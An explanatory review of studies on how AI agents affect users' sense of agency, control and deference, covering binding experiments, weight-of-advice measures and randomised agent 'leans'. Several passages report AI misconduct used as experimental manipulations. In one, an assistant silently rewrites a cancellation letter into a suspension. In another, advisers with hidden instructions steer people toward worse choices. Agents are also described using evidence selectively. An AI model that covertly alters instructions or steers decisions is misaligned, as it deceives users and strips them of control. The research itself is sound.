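# How AI agents affect their users' agency and reliance on advice

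## What agency and reliance mean when an AI agent does the work

An AI agent, or agentic system, is an AI system that uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out a task of many steps, making choices as it goes rather than only answering a question. People now give such systems whole tasks, such as analyzing data, booking travel, or writing software. Researchers study whether these users still feel in control, how far they follow the agent, and what they can still do without it. They take the term "agency" from philosophy and psychology, where it has several meanings, and "reliance" from older work on automation, where its meaning is too narrow to cover agents that do whole tasks.

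### Human agency and its neighbours

Human agency is a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately by acting in the world. This definition closely follows the one in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores AI models on six dimensions of support for human agency. The paper draws on an account by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, who set three conditions for agency. The individual must be distinct from its surroundings, it must drive their interaction more than the surroundings do, and its action must meet some norm. If a person's arm jerks because of Parkinson's disease, the movement is not an exercise of agency because it meets no norm of the person's own.

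Anthropologists define agency differently. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an ethnography of 51 daily chatbot users, treats it as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world, which social and technical forces enable or constrain. On this view, a person's agency depends on their work, their family and the institutions they deal with. The choice of definition affects what counts as a gain. If a chatbot helps someone write a better job application, the first definition suggests that their agency has grown. Under the second, we would also have to ask whether employers respond any differently once every other applicant has the same chatbot.

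Sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling an action and its results. Someone who presses a disconnected button at a pedestrian crossing and sees the light change may have this feeling without the control. Beacock and colleagues distinguish it from a broader impression of being capable, which is what their interviewees mostly described. They warn that these perceived gains in capability may be illusory, or may come with more confidence but no new skill.

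Autonomy, or self-government, means acting on goals and values that one endorses as one's own. Agency, in the sense of capacity, is how much a person can bring about. A prisoner can have a good deal of autonomy but little power to act on it, while a cult member with ample resources may have a good deal of power but little autonomy. Research on human–computer interaction does not always distinguish the two. For example, *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes both in terms of exercising control and pursuing goals one endorses.

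Sourcehood is a term from the philosophy of free will for the extent to which a person is the ultimate source of their own actions. Sturgeon and colleagues apply it to users who ask an AI model to make a major decision for them, such as whether to quit a job, and say they will act on the reply. A user who then resigns does so themselves, perhaps gladly, but the decision came from the model.

A person who delegates tedious work to an AI agent can bring about more of what they want (capacity), but is the source of fewer of the choices involved (sourcehood). People don't mind this when the choice is trivial, such as the name of a temporary file. Much of the disagreement over whether AI agents empower or diminish people is about which choices a person has to make themselves for the result to count as theirs, and no definition of agency settles that question.

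### Reliance, and why it needs an answer key

Reliance is acting on an AI system's advice or output. For example, a doctor might read a scan alongside an AI system's opinion, and a biopsy might later show whether that opinion was correct. Reliance is appropriate if the doctor follows correct opinions and rejects mistaken ones. Following a mistaken opinion is overreliance, as is following any opinion further than the evidence warrants. Rejecting a correct opinion is underreliance. The more general idea in research on automation is that people's reliance should match what the system can do.

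Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a 2026 trial from the AI company Anthropic, point out that the standard approach can define overreliance, underreliance and appropriate reliance only where there is a ground truth, such as the biopsy. Much expert work has none. The analysts in their trial evaluated an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, and had to decide, for example, whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). A competent analyst could defend either. Someone who takes the agent's suggestion here has made no error, so the standard definition of overreliance does not apply.

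When a choice has more than one defensible answer, letting the agent's preference settle it is better called deference. An experimenter can detect deference by randomly assigning the agent a preference, called its lean, and checking whether people's choices follow it. Analysts who relied on their own judgement would match the lean about half the time. The 50 analysts in this trial matched it 86% of the time.

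That figure does not by itself show that anyone gave up their judgement. The agent argued honestly for its side, and some analysts may have found its argument good. An analyst who sees a choice as a toss-up also loses little by taking a colleague's suggestion. The worry is that if one widely used agent makes the same suggestion to thousands of analysts, its preferences will determine choices in a great many studies, and the variety that independent analysts would have produced will disappear even if no one makes a mistake.

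### From adviser to agent

A person using an adviser asks a question, reads the answer, decides and then acts, whereas a person using an agent states a goal and gets back finished work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task, and notes that agents given vague instructions in everyday language have wide discretion over how they use that authority. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study in which 20 university students gave five everyday tasks to an agent called OpenClaw, the students had to decide what to hand over, whereas chatbot users would have been judging answers. The students often tolerated imperfect output, but not unauthorised action when the task was irreversible or other people could see the result.

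People are more cautious about AI that acts for them than about AI that advises them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) offered participants a choice of AI advisers, or none, for three levels of involvement. They chose none in 12% of cases when the AI would only advise, 27% when it would draft something and 38% when it would act for them. The drafting tasks involved different situations from the others, so the 27% figure is less comparable. This caution can lead people to forgo gains. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a negotiation experiment, AI gave the same kind of help as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that negotiated on the person's behalf. The delegate produced the largest gains, but when asked which they would use again, only 47 people chose it, compared with 107 who chose the adviser.

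*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how an agent uses its discretion. A teacher planning a school trip asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and six adults, giving the ages because younger visitors probably pay less. The agent returns a price. The teacher reviews the agent's steps, confirms that the price matches the aquarium's website and fits the budget, and tells the agent to buy the tickets. On the day of the trip, the aquarium demands a surcharge because its prices also depend on residency, and the agent had assumed that every pupil lived in the state.

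The price was correct for the request as the teacher worded it but wrong for this teacher and these pupils. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' terms, it was "task-valid" but not "user-valid". A human adviser would probably have mentioned that residents pay less and asked where the children lived. The agent's price amounted to advice to treat all the children as residents, and the teacher took that advice by paying. But the teacher never saw it as advice, so had no chance to weigh it.

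The teacher was not careless, either. Those checks would have caught an invented price or a misread web page, but they could not have revealed a question that nobody had asked. A log of the agent's steps has the same weakness, because it shows only what the agent did and the user has to imagine the alternatives. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran their own experiment with 48 novice data analysts and found that people who saw a single defensible result tended to anchor on it.

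Better models help less than one might expect. An agent that always met the request as stated could still have bought the wrong tickets, because the teacher hadn't mentioned the fact that mattered. The agent could ask about every gap in every request, but then the teacher would spend the afternoon answering questions, which delegating was meant to avoid.

Users also cannot assume that an agent fills gaps neutrally. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents identical numerical evidence with different descriptions of what the numbers were about. Some agents worked differently depending on the description. They could run extra analyses or use the evidence selectively until it supported the conclusion their prior beliefs favoured. Those beliefs rarely appear in any record the user could read.

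Having people plan and an agent execute is sensible as long as the two kinds of decision stay separate. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that people keep the decisions that matter: the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, and the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret the results. In about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic did find that people made most of the planning decisions and the agent made most of the execution decisions. The two kinds of decision overlapped in the aquarium case, where residency looked like a detail of execution but determined whether the school had bought the right tickets.

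Final approval is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In an experiment by Yang, people managed a fictional $10,000 investment, chose to withdraw completely and told a scripted AI assistant to write the cancellation letter. For 60 participants, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and it didn't mention the change. Of these, 45 sent the letter. They rated how much the assistant had questioned their decision at 2.57 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.52 among people whose assistant had done as they asked.

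Some of the 45 may have been content with the swap, since 43% of the people who got the letter they wanted also said in the end that they preferred to suspend. But 11 of the 45 still said afterwards that they wanted to cancel. Participants could ask for changes to the letter but could not edit it, and no real money was at stake, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen in ordinary life. It does support Yang's point that having the final say on whether to use a document does not give a person control over the action it carries out.

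### Four things to measure

Since agency is a capacity, nobody can read it off directly. Researchers measure four things that bear on it.

| Quantity | How researchers get at it |
|---|---|
| What users feel | Ratings of control, ownership, confidence or capability, and indirect measures of the sense of agency |
| How far users defer | Whether people follow advice that the experimenter has made wrong, or a lean that the experimenter has set at random |
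| What users can still do unaided | Tests of skill or understanding once the AI is gone |
| How the model behaves | Scores for the model's replies, for instance whether it asks about residency before it buys |

It would be convenient if these moved together, so that a quick questionnaire could stand in for the rest. They often do not.

People can become more confident while their reliance on AI gets worse. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. When the experimenters deliberately made the AI's advice wrong, people's confidence nearly doubled, and they were right about a third as often. Because the questions had correct answers, this is overreliance in the strict sense. Paying people for accuracy made them more willing to override the advice but did not restore their willingness to withhold judgement. Confidence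 is related to the sense of agency but distinct from it, and real systems are not deliberately wrong, so these results don't show how large the effect would be in everyday use. But confidence rose as accuracy fell, which is a reason to doubt that confidence is a sign of good judgement.

The trial of the 50 analysts showed a similar pattern in a task with no correct answer. More than half the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer when Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices. Ownership ratings alone would have shown little sign of a problem.

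*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) offers evidence about unaided ability from a study in which people wrote code with a chatbot or with a coding agent. They found the agent more helpful and easier to use and preferred it to the chatbot, though most liked being able to switch between the two best. The agent made them more productive, but they reported understanding the work less well. Understanding is not quite the same as being able to do the job alone, but it is hard to repair a program one does not understand. Since the users knew this about their understanding and still wanted the agent, their preference can be read as a reasonable trade by people who had something to finish. Whether it stays reasonable depends on how often they will later have to work without the agent, which helpfulness ratings do not measure.

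Agency support is behaviour by an AI model that researchers believe preserves or strengthens the user's agency, such as asking a clarifying question or declining to make a major life decision for someone. It needs its own measure because it describes the model's replies, and a model can score well on it without anyone having checked what happens to its users. In one version of Yang's experiment, before drafting the cancellation letter, the assistant politely asked whether the person wanted to hear its view or go straight ahead. The question seems to respect the user's choice, but only 61% of people in that version went on to send the letter they had asked for, compared with 88% of those whose assistant simply wrote it. The question may have led some of them to abandon a decision they had already settled on, or it may have prompted second thoughts that they were glad to have.

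## Measuring whether users feel in control

Researchers measure the sense of agency in two ways. In explicit measures, people report how much control they felt or how responsible they were for what happened. In implicit measures, researchers infer the feeling from behaviour not obviously connected with control, usually people's judgements of short time intervals. The feeling may have practical consequences. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021) mentions a proposal that operators who lose their sense of agency over automated equipment become worse at taking over when the equipment fails.

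### Asking people directly

Most researchers measure whether users feel in control by asking them. Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Whose mind is it anyway?*, reviewed 27 papers on agency and technologies that extend human abilities. Most used self-reports, often a single question on a seven-point scale.

Ratings are easy to collect and work for tasks of any length, since a person can rate their control over a keypress or over a month's work, but it is hard to know what a rating refers to. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) collected pairs of tasks that the same person had done with AI, one high in felt ownership and one low. A research mentor felt more ownership of speech-recognition software built by a team of agents than of a student paper they had directed, which the students had revised with AI. A postdoctoral researcher felt more ownership of a robotics task than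 of a conference website because they did the robotics task out of self-interest and the website out of duty, a reason unrelated to how many choices the AI made.

Reis, Weller and Muth (2022), in *To follow or not to follow*, found that people who received advice from others rated their agency higher after good outcomes than after bad ones. If the same holds for AI agents, users will feel more in control with a competent agent than with a clumsy one, even if both agents make every choice for them.

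People can also follow an AI system closely without feeling that they have given up control. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral decisions, participants who had read an AI model's reasoning described it as a guide towards the correct answer. They still regarded the decision as theirs, and one described "making this decision entirely on my own". They may have been right, since a person who is persuaded by a good argument has still decided. But a rating would be the same whether the person had weighed the argument or merely adopted it, and the 50 analysts' ownership ratings have the same limitation.

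*Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) points out that people can also fail to feel in control even when they play a central part in causing something. Such mismatches between feeling and actual control are one reason psychologists wanted a measure that does not rely on people's opinions about their own control.

### How intentional binding works

The main implicit measure is intentional binding, which some papers call temporal binding. People tend to underestimate the time between a deliberate action and its result. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras described this effect in 2002, and researchers have since used its size as an indirect sign of how strongly people feel they caused the result.

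A trial from Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, goes like this:

1. A white circle grows on the screen, and the participant presses the space bar to stop it.
2. A tone sounds at the moment of the keypress.
3. After a delay of 600, 800 or 1,000 milliseconds, the circle turns green.
4. The participant holds down the space bar for as long as they think passed between the tone and the change of colour.

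In a baseline version, the participant presses nothing and the circle stops by itself. The tone and delays are the same, and the participant reproduces the gap as before.

The score for each trial is the reproduced interval divided by the real one. A score of 1 is a perfect reproduction, and lower scores mean stronger binding. In a made-up example, the real delay is 800 milliseconds. A participant who only watches the circle holds the key for 840 milliseconds, a score of 1.05. When they stop the circle themselves, they hold it for 720 milliseconds, a score of 0.90. The binding effect is the difference of 0.15, or 120 milliseconds.

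The comparison between the watching and acting scores matters more than either score alone. Someone who is slow to release keys might score 1.20 when watching and 1.05 when acting. They would overestimate both gaps but show as much binding as the first participant.

In other versions, participants estimate the gap as a number, or watch a clock hand and report where it was when they acted and when the effect came. Nobody mentions control in any of these tasks, so participants cannot easily give the answer they think the experimenter wants.

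Researchers still dispute whether binding measures agency at all. As Le and colleagues acknowledge, some experimenters have found binding between causally linked events that involved no intentional action, and others have found similar binding for voluntary and involuntary movements. Binding may therefore reflect a belief that one event caused another, regardless of who or what was the cause. Comparing keypresses with a baseline in which people press nothing does not settle the dispute, because the two conditions differ in movement and causation as well as intention. Comparing two conditions in which people make the same keypress is more informative.

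### Autopilots and the first results on automation

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both kinds of measure in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in controlling aircraft, supervised a plane on a set path. When another aircraft got in the way, the plane needed a new heading, which had to be entered into the autopilot with a scroll wheel and then activated with a button.

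The experimenters divided this work between the participant and the computer in four ways. The participant did all of it, the computer chose the heading, the computer chose and entered the heading and the participant only pressed the button, or the computer did everything. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the conflict was over. Participants estimated this delay on each trial. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

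Each increase in automation lengthened participants' delay estimates and lowered their ratings. The average correlation between a participant's delay estimates and ratings was −0.84. Berberian and colleagues took this as support for using binding to measure the sense of agency.

The most relevant result for AI agents comes from the three conditions in which participants pressed the button. They took the same final action in all three, but judged the delay as longer when the computer had done more of the work beforehand. Someone who only presses the button is much like a user who clicks to approve an agent's finished plan, so a measurement taken at the moment of approval might still reflect how much the user contributed earlier.

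The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Berberian and colleagues calculated it for each person from four points, one per level of automation, and any two quantities that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly. The sample was also small, and automation had no significant effect at the shortest delay.

Later work suggests that the sense of agency need not decline smoothly as assistance increases. Villa and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Coyle and others measured binding while a computer helped people point and click. Mild assistance left the sense of agency intact, but it dropped rapidly when the computer helped more. If AI agents have a similar effect, designers could automate a good deal before users felt less in control, though a threshold found in pointing at targets may not exist in writing or analysis.

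Legaspi, Xu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the wider field in *The sense of agency in human-AI interactions*. They found some interest in giving AI systems their own sense of agency, but thought the immediate benefit to design was unclear. They saw more value in studying how people's sense of agency responds to an AI system that seems to be in control. They also found almost no research on AI systems that adapt as a user's sense of agency changes, mainly because it is hard to model and infer in complex natural settings.

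### When the two measures disagree

Berberian and colleagues changed what people did, whereas Le and colleagues kept the person's action the same and changed only whether a partner could also act. For their first experiment, Le and colleagues recruited 142 people online and analysed data from 123 of them. Each person did 24 trials alone, 24 with a virtual partner and 24 in which they only watched.

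Participants lost points on every trial. They lost fewer the longer they waited to stop the circle, but lost the most if it turned red first. Bobby, shown as a smiling emoji, was a simple program that could also stop the circle. It was set to respond on 30% of trials, and only once the circle had passed 80% of its maximum size. After reproducing the time gap, participants rated their control over the outcome on a slider from 1 to 100. Le and colleagues excluded trials on which the participant had not acted, both with and without Bobby, so their comparison covers only trials where the participant stopped the circle.

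People rated their control lower with Bobby than when alone, but their binding was stronger with Bobby. The second experiment recruited 110 people and analysed data from 102. It used slightly longer delays and added a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act.

| Condition | Control rating, experiment 1 | Interval score, experiment 1 | Control rating, experiment 2 | Interval score, experiment 2 |
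|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 68.7 | 0.98 | 71.6 | 0.89 |
| Bobby watching | not used | not used | 69.7 | 0.87 |
| Bobby able to act | 63.5 | 0.91 | 62.0 | 0.84 |

Ratings fell modestly in the first experiment (Cohen's d = 0.28, or 0.28 standard deviations) and more in the second (d = 0.58). Binding increased by a small amount in both (d = 0.24 and 0.28). In the first experiment, that increase was about 56 milliseconds on an 800-millisecond gap.

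The statistical support is also stronger for the ratings than for binding. Le and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference, and treat values above 3 as support for a difference. The accumulated evidence from both experiments gave a factor above 1,000 for the ratings and 3 for binding.

In the first experiment, people who only watched the circle stop by itself rated their control at 32 out of 100 on average, although they had none. Without a baseline like this one, a tester who saw the same score from the user of an AI agent might wrongly conclude that the user had kept some control.

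Le and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible when somebody else could also act. A person working with Bobby has to consider what Bobby might do, which complicates the decision and leaves them feeling less in control afterwards. In the second experiment, when Bobby only watched, people rated their control about as high as when they were alone, and significantly higher than when Bobby could act. This supports the explanation and rules out the idea that Bobby's presence alone lowers ratings.

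Le and colleagues suggest that binding was stronger with Bobby because people had more choice. Alone, they had to press the key or lose the most points, whereas with Bobby they could press it or leave the job to Bobby. Earlier work makes this plausible. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a review of research on social agency, describes an experiment in which people's sense of agency grew with the number of alternatives they had. Another possible explanation is that people keep closer track of their own actions when someone else could have produced the same result.

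Two other explanations fit less well. One is that thinking about Bobby increased mental load, but load reduced binding in earlier studies. The other is that the brain merged the sound and sight of a single event, but these were similar with and without Bobby.

The second experiment provides much weaker evidence about binding than about ratings. Le and colleagues conclude that binding increased only when Bobby could act, but the data do not show this. The score when Bobby watched fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either, so Bobby's mere presence may also have had some effect.

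The binding scores came from how long people held a key, so it would also be wrong to describe the result as a finding about the brain. *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) nevertheless reported that "unconscious brain activity" tracked people's own actions more closely.

Reis and colleagues found a similar difference between ratings of agency and binding when people took advice. Good outcomes raised ratings, while bad outcomes strengthened binding. Dissent raised ratings compared with consensus but did not change binding. The two measures seem to agree when people's actual part in a task changes a lot, as in the flight simulator, and to differ when the action stays the same but its social setting or result changes. An AI agent usually changes people's part in the task, the social setting and the result together, so neither measure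 can replace the other.

### Does having the AI choose make people learn less?

If people feel less involved when an AI system decides, they may also learn less from the outcome. Kaiser, Giersiepen and colleagues (*Agency and Adaptation*, 2025) tested this with 141 people who played an online game alongside an AI avatar. On each trial, either the person or the AI chose between two options, and either the person or the AI won or lost money as a result.

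People confirmed the result faster when they had made the choice themselves. They were also more likely to repeat choices that had won and drop choices that had lost ("win-stay/lose-switch" behaviour). This held regardless of who received the money. Kaiser and colleagues conclude that making decisions actively helps people adapt to feedback more efficiently than passively following AI does.

*The Interplay of Decision Agency, Outcome Evaluation and Outcome Ownership* (Huber, 2024), a master's thesis by one of the co-authors, appears to analyse the same 141 people and gives reasons for caution. The options were coloured squares, and the experimenters had fixed the wins and losses in advance, though participants did not know this. There was no rule to discover, so sticking with a winning colour could not improve anyone's results. Doing so shows that people responded to feedback, but not that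 they learned effectively from it.

Huber's analysis of the choices also differs from the later analysis. People tended to stay with a winning colour whether they or the robot had picked it. They were less likely to abandon a colour they had picked themselves, even after it lost, which looks more like attachment to their own decisions than good adaptation. Huber counted only pairs of trials in which the participant had kept the first result and made the second choice, which may explain some of the difference.

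Participants also weren't really following advice. Unlike a user who can reject an agent's suggestion, they had to confirm the robot's choice with a keypress, and do it again if they pressed the wrong key. The experiment does support a small difference in engagement, since people confirmed results about two or three hundredths of a second faster after their own choices. To find out whether following AI harms learning, experimenters would need a game with something to learn, advice that people could refuse, and a final round without the AI.

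### Looking for agency in brain activity

Villa and colleagues hoped to track the sense of agency continuously, without interrupting people with questions. They analysed brain recordings from 27 people who had played the Columbia Card Task, a gambling game in which players turn over cards that win points until they reach one that loses them. Participants were told in one condition that an AI-based system was monitoring their brains and playing inaudible sounds to sharpen their visual processing, and in the other that the system was off. The system did not exist, and the game was rigged.

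The deception mostly worked. Fourteen participants fully believed in the system and 11 had minor suspicions. On average, they agreed that it had improved their performance. The researchers recorded electrical activity through the scalp using electroencephalography (EEG) and analyzed two frequency ranges, alpha and low beta, that earlier researchers had linked to the sense of agency during movement.

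Alpha power was 0.13 units lower, and low beta power 0.15 units lower, when people thought they had no assistance. Villa and colleagues interpret this as a stronger sense of agency without AI. But later, in their discussion, they describe the reverse result, saying that power decreased when people thought they had assistance. They also cite earlier work in which higher power in these ranges went with a stronger sense of agency. By that standard, their measurements would suggest that people felt more agency when they believed the AI was helping.

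Asking participants to rate how much control they felt might have helped to decide between these readings, but the experimenters did not ask, to avoid drawing attention to the subject. Attention, mental load and fatigue can also change alpha activity. Whether a card won or lost affected alpha power about ten times as much as the supposed assistance did. The experiment shows that believing in AI help can alter brain activity, but it does not show whether people felt more or less in control.

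### From a keypress to an hour of delegated work

Binding requires one action, one effect and a short gap between them. Someone who asks an agent to analyse a spreadsheet and comes back an hour later has given an instruction, perhaps answered a few questions, and received a result that depends on dozens of choices. If a tester asked how long the hour felt, the answer would depend heavily on what the person did while waiting.

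The best argument for using binding anyway is that, in the flight simulator, earlier involvement affected how people perceived the delay after the final button press. A tester could measure binding each time a user approves one of an agent's steps. But the earlier work in the simulator was a single choice of heading, repeated over nine similar trials. An hour of analysis by an agent is very different, and the user may not know what the agent decided. The method also needs repeated trials. Le and colleagues dropped anyone with fewer than eight usable trials in a condition, and few people approve eight comparable plans in an afternoon.

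More fundamentally, a measure of perceived timing cannot detect a loss of control over wording. The people in Yang's experiment who sent the altered investment letter had lost that control, but they could still have shown strong binding between pressing the button and seeing a confirmation. They would have been correct that their keypress sent the letter.

Binding is better suited to tasks where person and machine respond to each other within a second or two, such as assisted steering or pointing. For longer work, testers should start with specific ratings. They can replace a single question about control with separate questions about whether the user made the main choices, could have changed the result, and would accept responsibility if it turned out badly. They should ask during the task as well as at the end, and before the user learns whether the result was good, because success raises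 ratings. For comparison, the study should include a condition without the agent and one in which people only watch. Based on the second Bobby experiment, testers could also add a condition in which the agent is present but cannot act.

Testers also need a record of how much control users actually had. They can log each consequential choice, note who made it, and ask the user afterwards which choices were theirs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an analysis involved 12 such choices and the user made four but remembers making nine. A rating of 80 out of 100 for control would then suggest misplaced confidence. If the user correctly remembers making four and still gives 80, they may have kept the choices they cared about. Testers can check this by having the agent depart from one of the user's stated wishes in a harmless, reversible way and seeing whether the user notices and can correct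 it.

A single session may still mislead, because people get used to their tools. *Agency Over Time* (Sarraf and Iden, 2026) presents the design of a four-week experiment that varies whether the user or the system starts the help and how far the user can steer it. Repeating the same questions and log check each week would show whether users' sense of control still matches the control they have.

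## Measuring how far users defer to an agent

To measure how far an agent changed someone's decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. They can ask for a decision before and after showing the advice, or give different people different advice and compare their decisions. Most standard measures use the before-and-after method, which works well when the question has a correct answer, but judgement calls need a comparison between people.

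### Weight of advice

Weight of advice is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that they move after seeing the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an analyst thinks a farming programme raised yields by 2%. An agent estimates 6%, and the analyst settles on 5%. The analyst has moved three of the four percentage points between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.75. It would be 0 if the analyst ignored the agent and 1 if they adopted its estimate. It would be below 0 if they moved away from the advice and above 1 if they moved past it.

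The measure becomes misleading when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the analyst had started at 5.8% and ended at 6.2% after seeing the agent's 6%, the score would be 0.4 divided by 0.2, or 2. If they had ended at 5.6%, it would be −1. Both scores look extreme, although the analyst barely changed their estimate. When the first estimate equals the advice, the score is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

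A few such cases can distort an average. The scores of 0.75 and 2 average 1.38, which would suggest that people overshoot the advice. Experimenters can avoid this by dividing the total movement by the total distance, which gives 3.4 divided by 4.2, or 0.81. They can also drop cases in which the two figures are close, but then they lose information about the effects of an agent agreeing with someone, which may include making that person more confident.

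A high score does not always mean overreliance, because the best weight depends on who is more accurate. If neither the person nor the agent is biased and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the advice this weight:

best weight = person's error variance / (person's error variance + agent's error variance)

If the analyst's estimates are typically off by four points and the agent's by two, the variances are 16 and 4, and the best weight to give the agent's estimate is 16/20, or 0.8. An analyst who scored 0.75 would have relied on the agent about the right amount. If the two were equally accurate, the best weight would be 0.5 and the same analyst would have relied on the agent too much. A tester can make this comparison only with questions whose answers are known.

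People also revise their estimates on reflection, even without advice, so a study needs a control group that makes two estimates with no advice in between.

### Switching to right and wrong advice

When people choose between options, experimenters can record their first choice, show them the advice and count how often they switch to the advised option. Experimenters need separate counts for right and wrong advice.

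In 100 invented cases, a user has two options and at first disagrees with the agent. The agent is right in 60 cases, and the user switches to the agent's choice in 45 of them (75%). The agent is wrong in the other 40, and the user switches in 20 (50%). A user with perfect judgement would switch in all of the first 60 cases and none of the other 40. The gap between 75% and 50% shows whether the user can tell good advice from bad, which the overall switching rate of 65% does not show.

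This user still gains from the agent, correcting 45 errors and making 20 new ones. If the agent were right in only 30 of the 100 cases, a user with the same habits would correct about 22 errors and make 35 new ones. A study with an accurate agent can therefore make users' habits look safer than they would be with a less accurate one.

Switching rates also leave out cases where the user and the agent agree from the start. If both are wrong, the user has no different answer to switch to, but the agent's agreement may have stopped them from checking their own.

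In September 2026, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published an experiment that compared people's preferences before and after AI advice. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people rated options for everyday financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a friend. The researchers designed one of the four options in each decision to be the best. Some of the AI advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option.

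The misaligned advisers raised the odds of preferring an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold. The largest shift was 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of people still called the misaligned adviser helpful, depending on the adviser and the type of decision. The researchers could call the result a shift towards worse choices because they had defined a best option. Such a definition is easier to accept when the inferior option is a product that does not exist than when it is a way of handling an argument with a friend.

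### Do people want an adviser's decisions or its reasons?

Someone may accept an adviser's conclusion but not the adviser's reasons, or the reverse. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tried to separate the two with 121 people from the US and the UK. The participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a work presentation. If a participant valued caring for others above achievement, the experimenters treated going to the party as the decision that person's values favoured.

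Each participant then saw replies from three AI advisers. For the person in this example, they would have been:

- **Matching decision and reasons:** go, because being there shows that you care about your friend.
- **Matching decision only:** go, because it shows competence and strengthens your reputation.
- **Matching reasons only:** stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

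When participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision, they picked the one that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that matched both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. The reasons-only adviser led the one that matched both by 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 13.7). *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* suggests that people may value an alternative view if it starts from values they share.

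A simpler explanation is that two of the three advisers recommended going to the party, so participants who wanted to hear "go" could divide their choices between two advisers, while those who wanted to hear "stay at home" had only one. Together, the two advisers that recommended the value-favoured decision received 60% of the choices. When the recommended decision was the same, matching reasons made a difference of only 1.9 points (interval −3.7 to 7.2).

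The experimenters also inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do. Some people who care deeply about their friends would still stay at home before a big presentation. They had also written a fourth reply for each dilemma, which recommended the other decision for the other value, but the experimenters showed each participant only three. Showing all four would have made the comparison fairer by giving each decision two advisers.

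Participants' preference for the reasons-only adviser weakened when they considered giving the advisers new tasks. Compared with their earlier choices, the balance moved 12.9 points towards the adviser that matched both, though no adviser was reliably ahead. In an exploratory analysis, participants with stronger value preferences were more likely to refuse help with some tasks. The third with the strongest preferences chose to have no AI adviser draft a message in 41% of their choices, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. Refusal was not significantly related to the strength of these preferences when the AI would act on its own.

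Participants chose advisers but never made the decisions themselves, so none of this shows whose advice they would follow. To measure reliance on reasons, an experimenter would have to ask each person what they intended to do, show them a single adviser's reply, and ask again.

### Randomising the agent's lean

Researchers cannot count switches to right and wrong advice on judgement calls, which Anthropic notes often depend on the experience and values of the person making them. Weight of advice does not require a correct answer, but it does require numerical estimates, and a user cannot move 75% of the way from one statistical method to another. Both measures also require users to decide before they see the advice, and people who hand over a whole task may not have done so by the time the agent proposes something.

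How often users agree with an agent is not enough to measure how far they defer to it, because they might have made the same choice without it. Suppose an agent always recommends yield per hectare and 90% of analysts use that metric. The agent had no effect if 90% would have used it anyway, but it raised use by 40 percentage points if only half would have.

An experimenter can separate these possibilities by flipping a coin for each analyst to set which of two defensible options, A or B, the agent favours. On average, the analysts whose agent favours A will have the same skills and prior opinions as those whose agent favours B. Any systematic difference in what they choose must come from the lean. Turner reproduces Anthropic's diagram of the method, in which the effect is the gap between the two groups in the share choosing A:

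effect of the lean = share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B

If users choose the option their agent favours 86% of the time, whether that is A or B, then 86% choose A when the agent favours A and 14% choose A when it favours B. The effect of the agent's lean on the share choosing A is 86 − 14, or 72 percentage points. If users follow the lean a share *f* of the time, the effect is *f* − (1 − *f*), or 2*f* − 1. It is zero when users follow the lean half the time and 100 points when they always follow it.

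The method also works if analysts already prefer one option. Suppose A is popular, so that 96% choose it when the agent favours it and 24% choose it even when the agent favours B. The effect is still 72 points. If the groups are the same size, the average rate of following the agent is still 86%.

The 72-point figure is easier to interpret than the 86% figure. If nobody deliberately does the opposite of what the agent suggests, 72% of choices would have come out differently had the coin landed the other way. The other 28% would have been the same either way, and half of those, or 14% of all choices, matched the agent's lean by chance. The headline of 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese press report on the trial, gives the share under AI control as 86%, which includes the matches by chance.

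### The trial of 50 analysts

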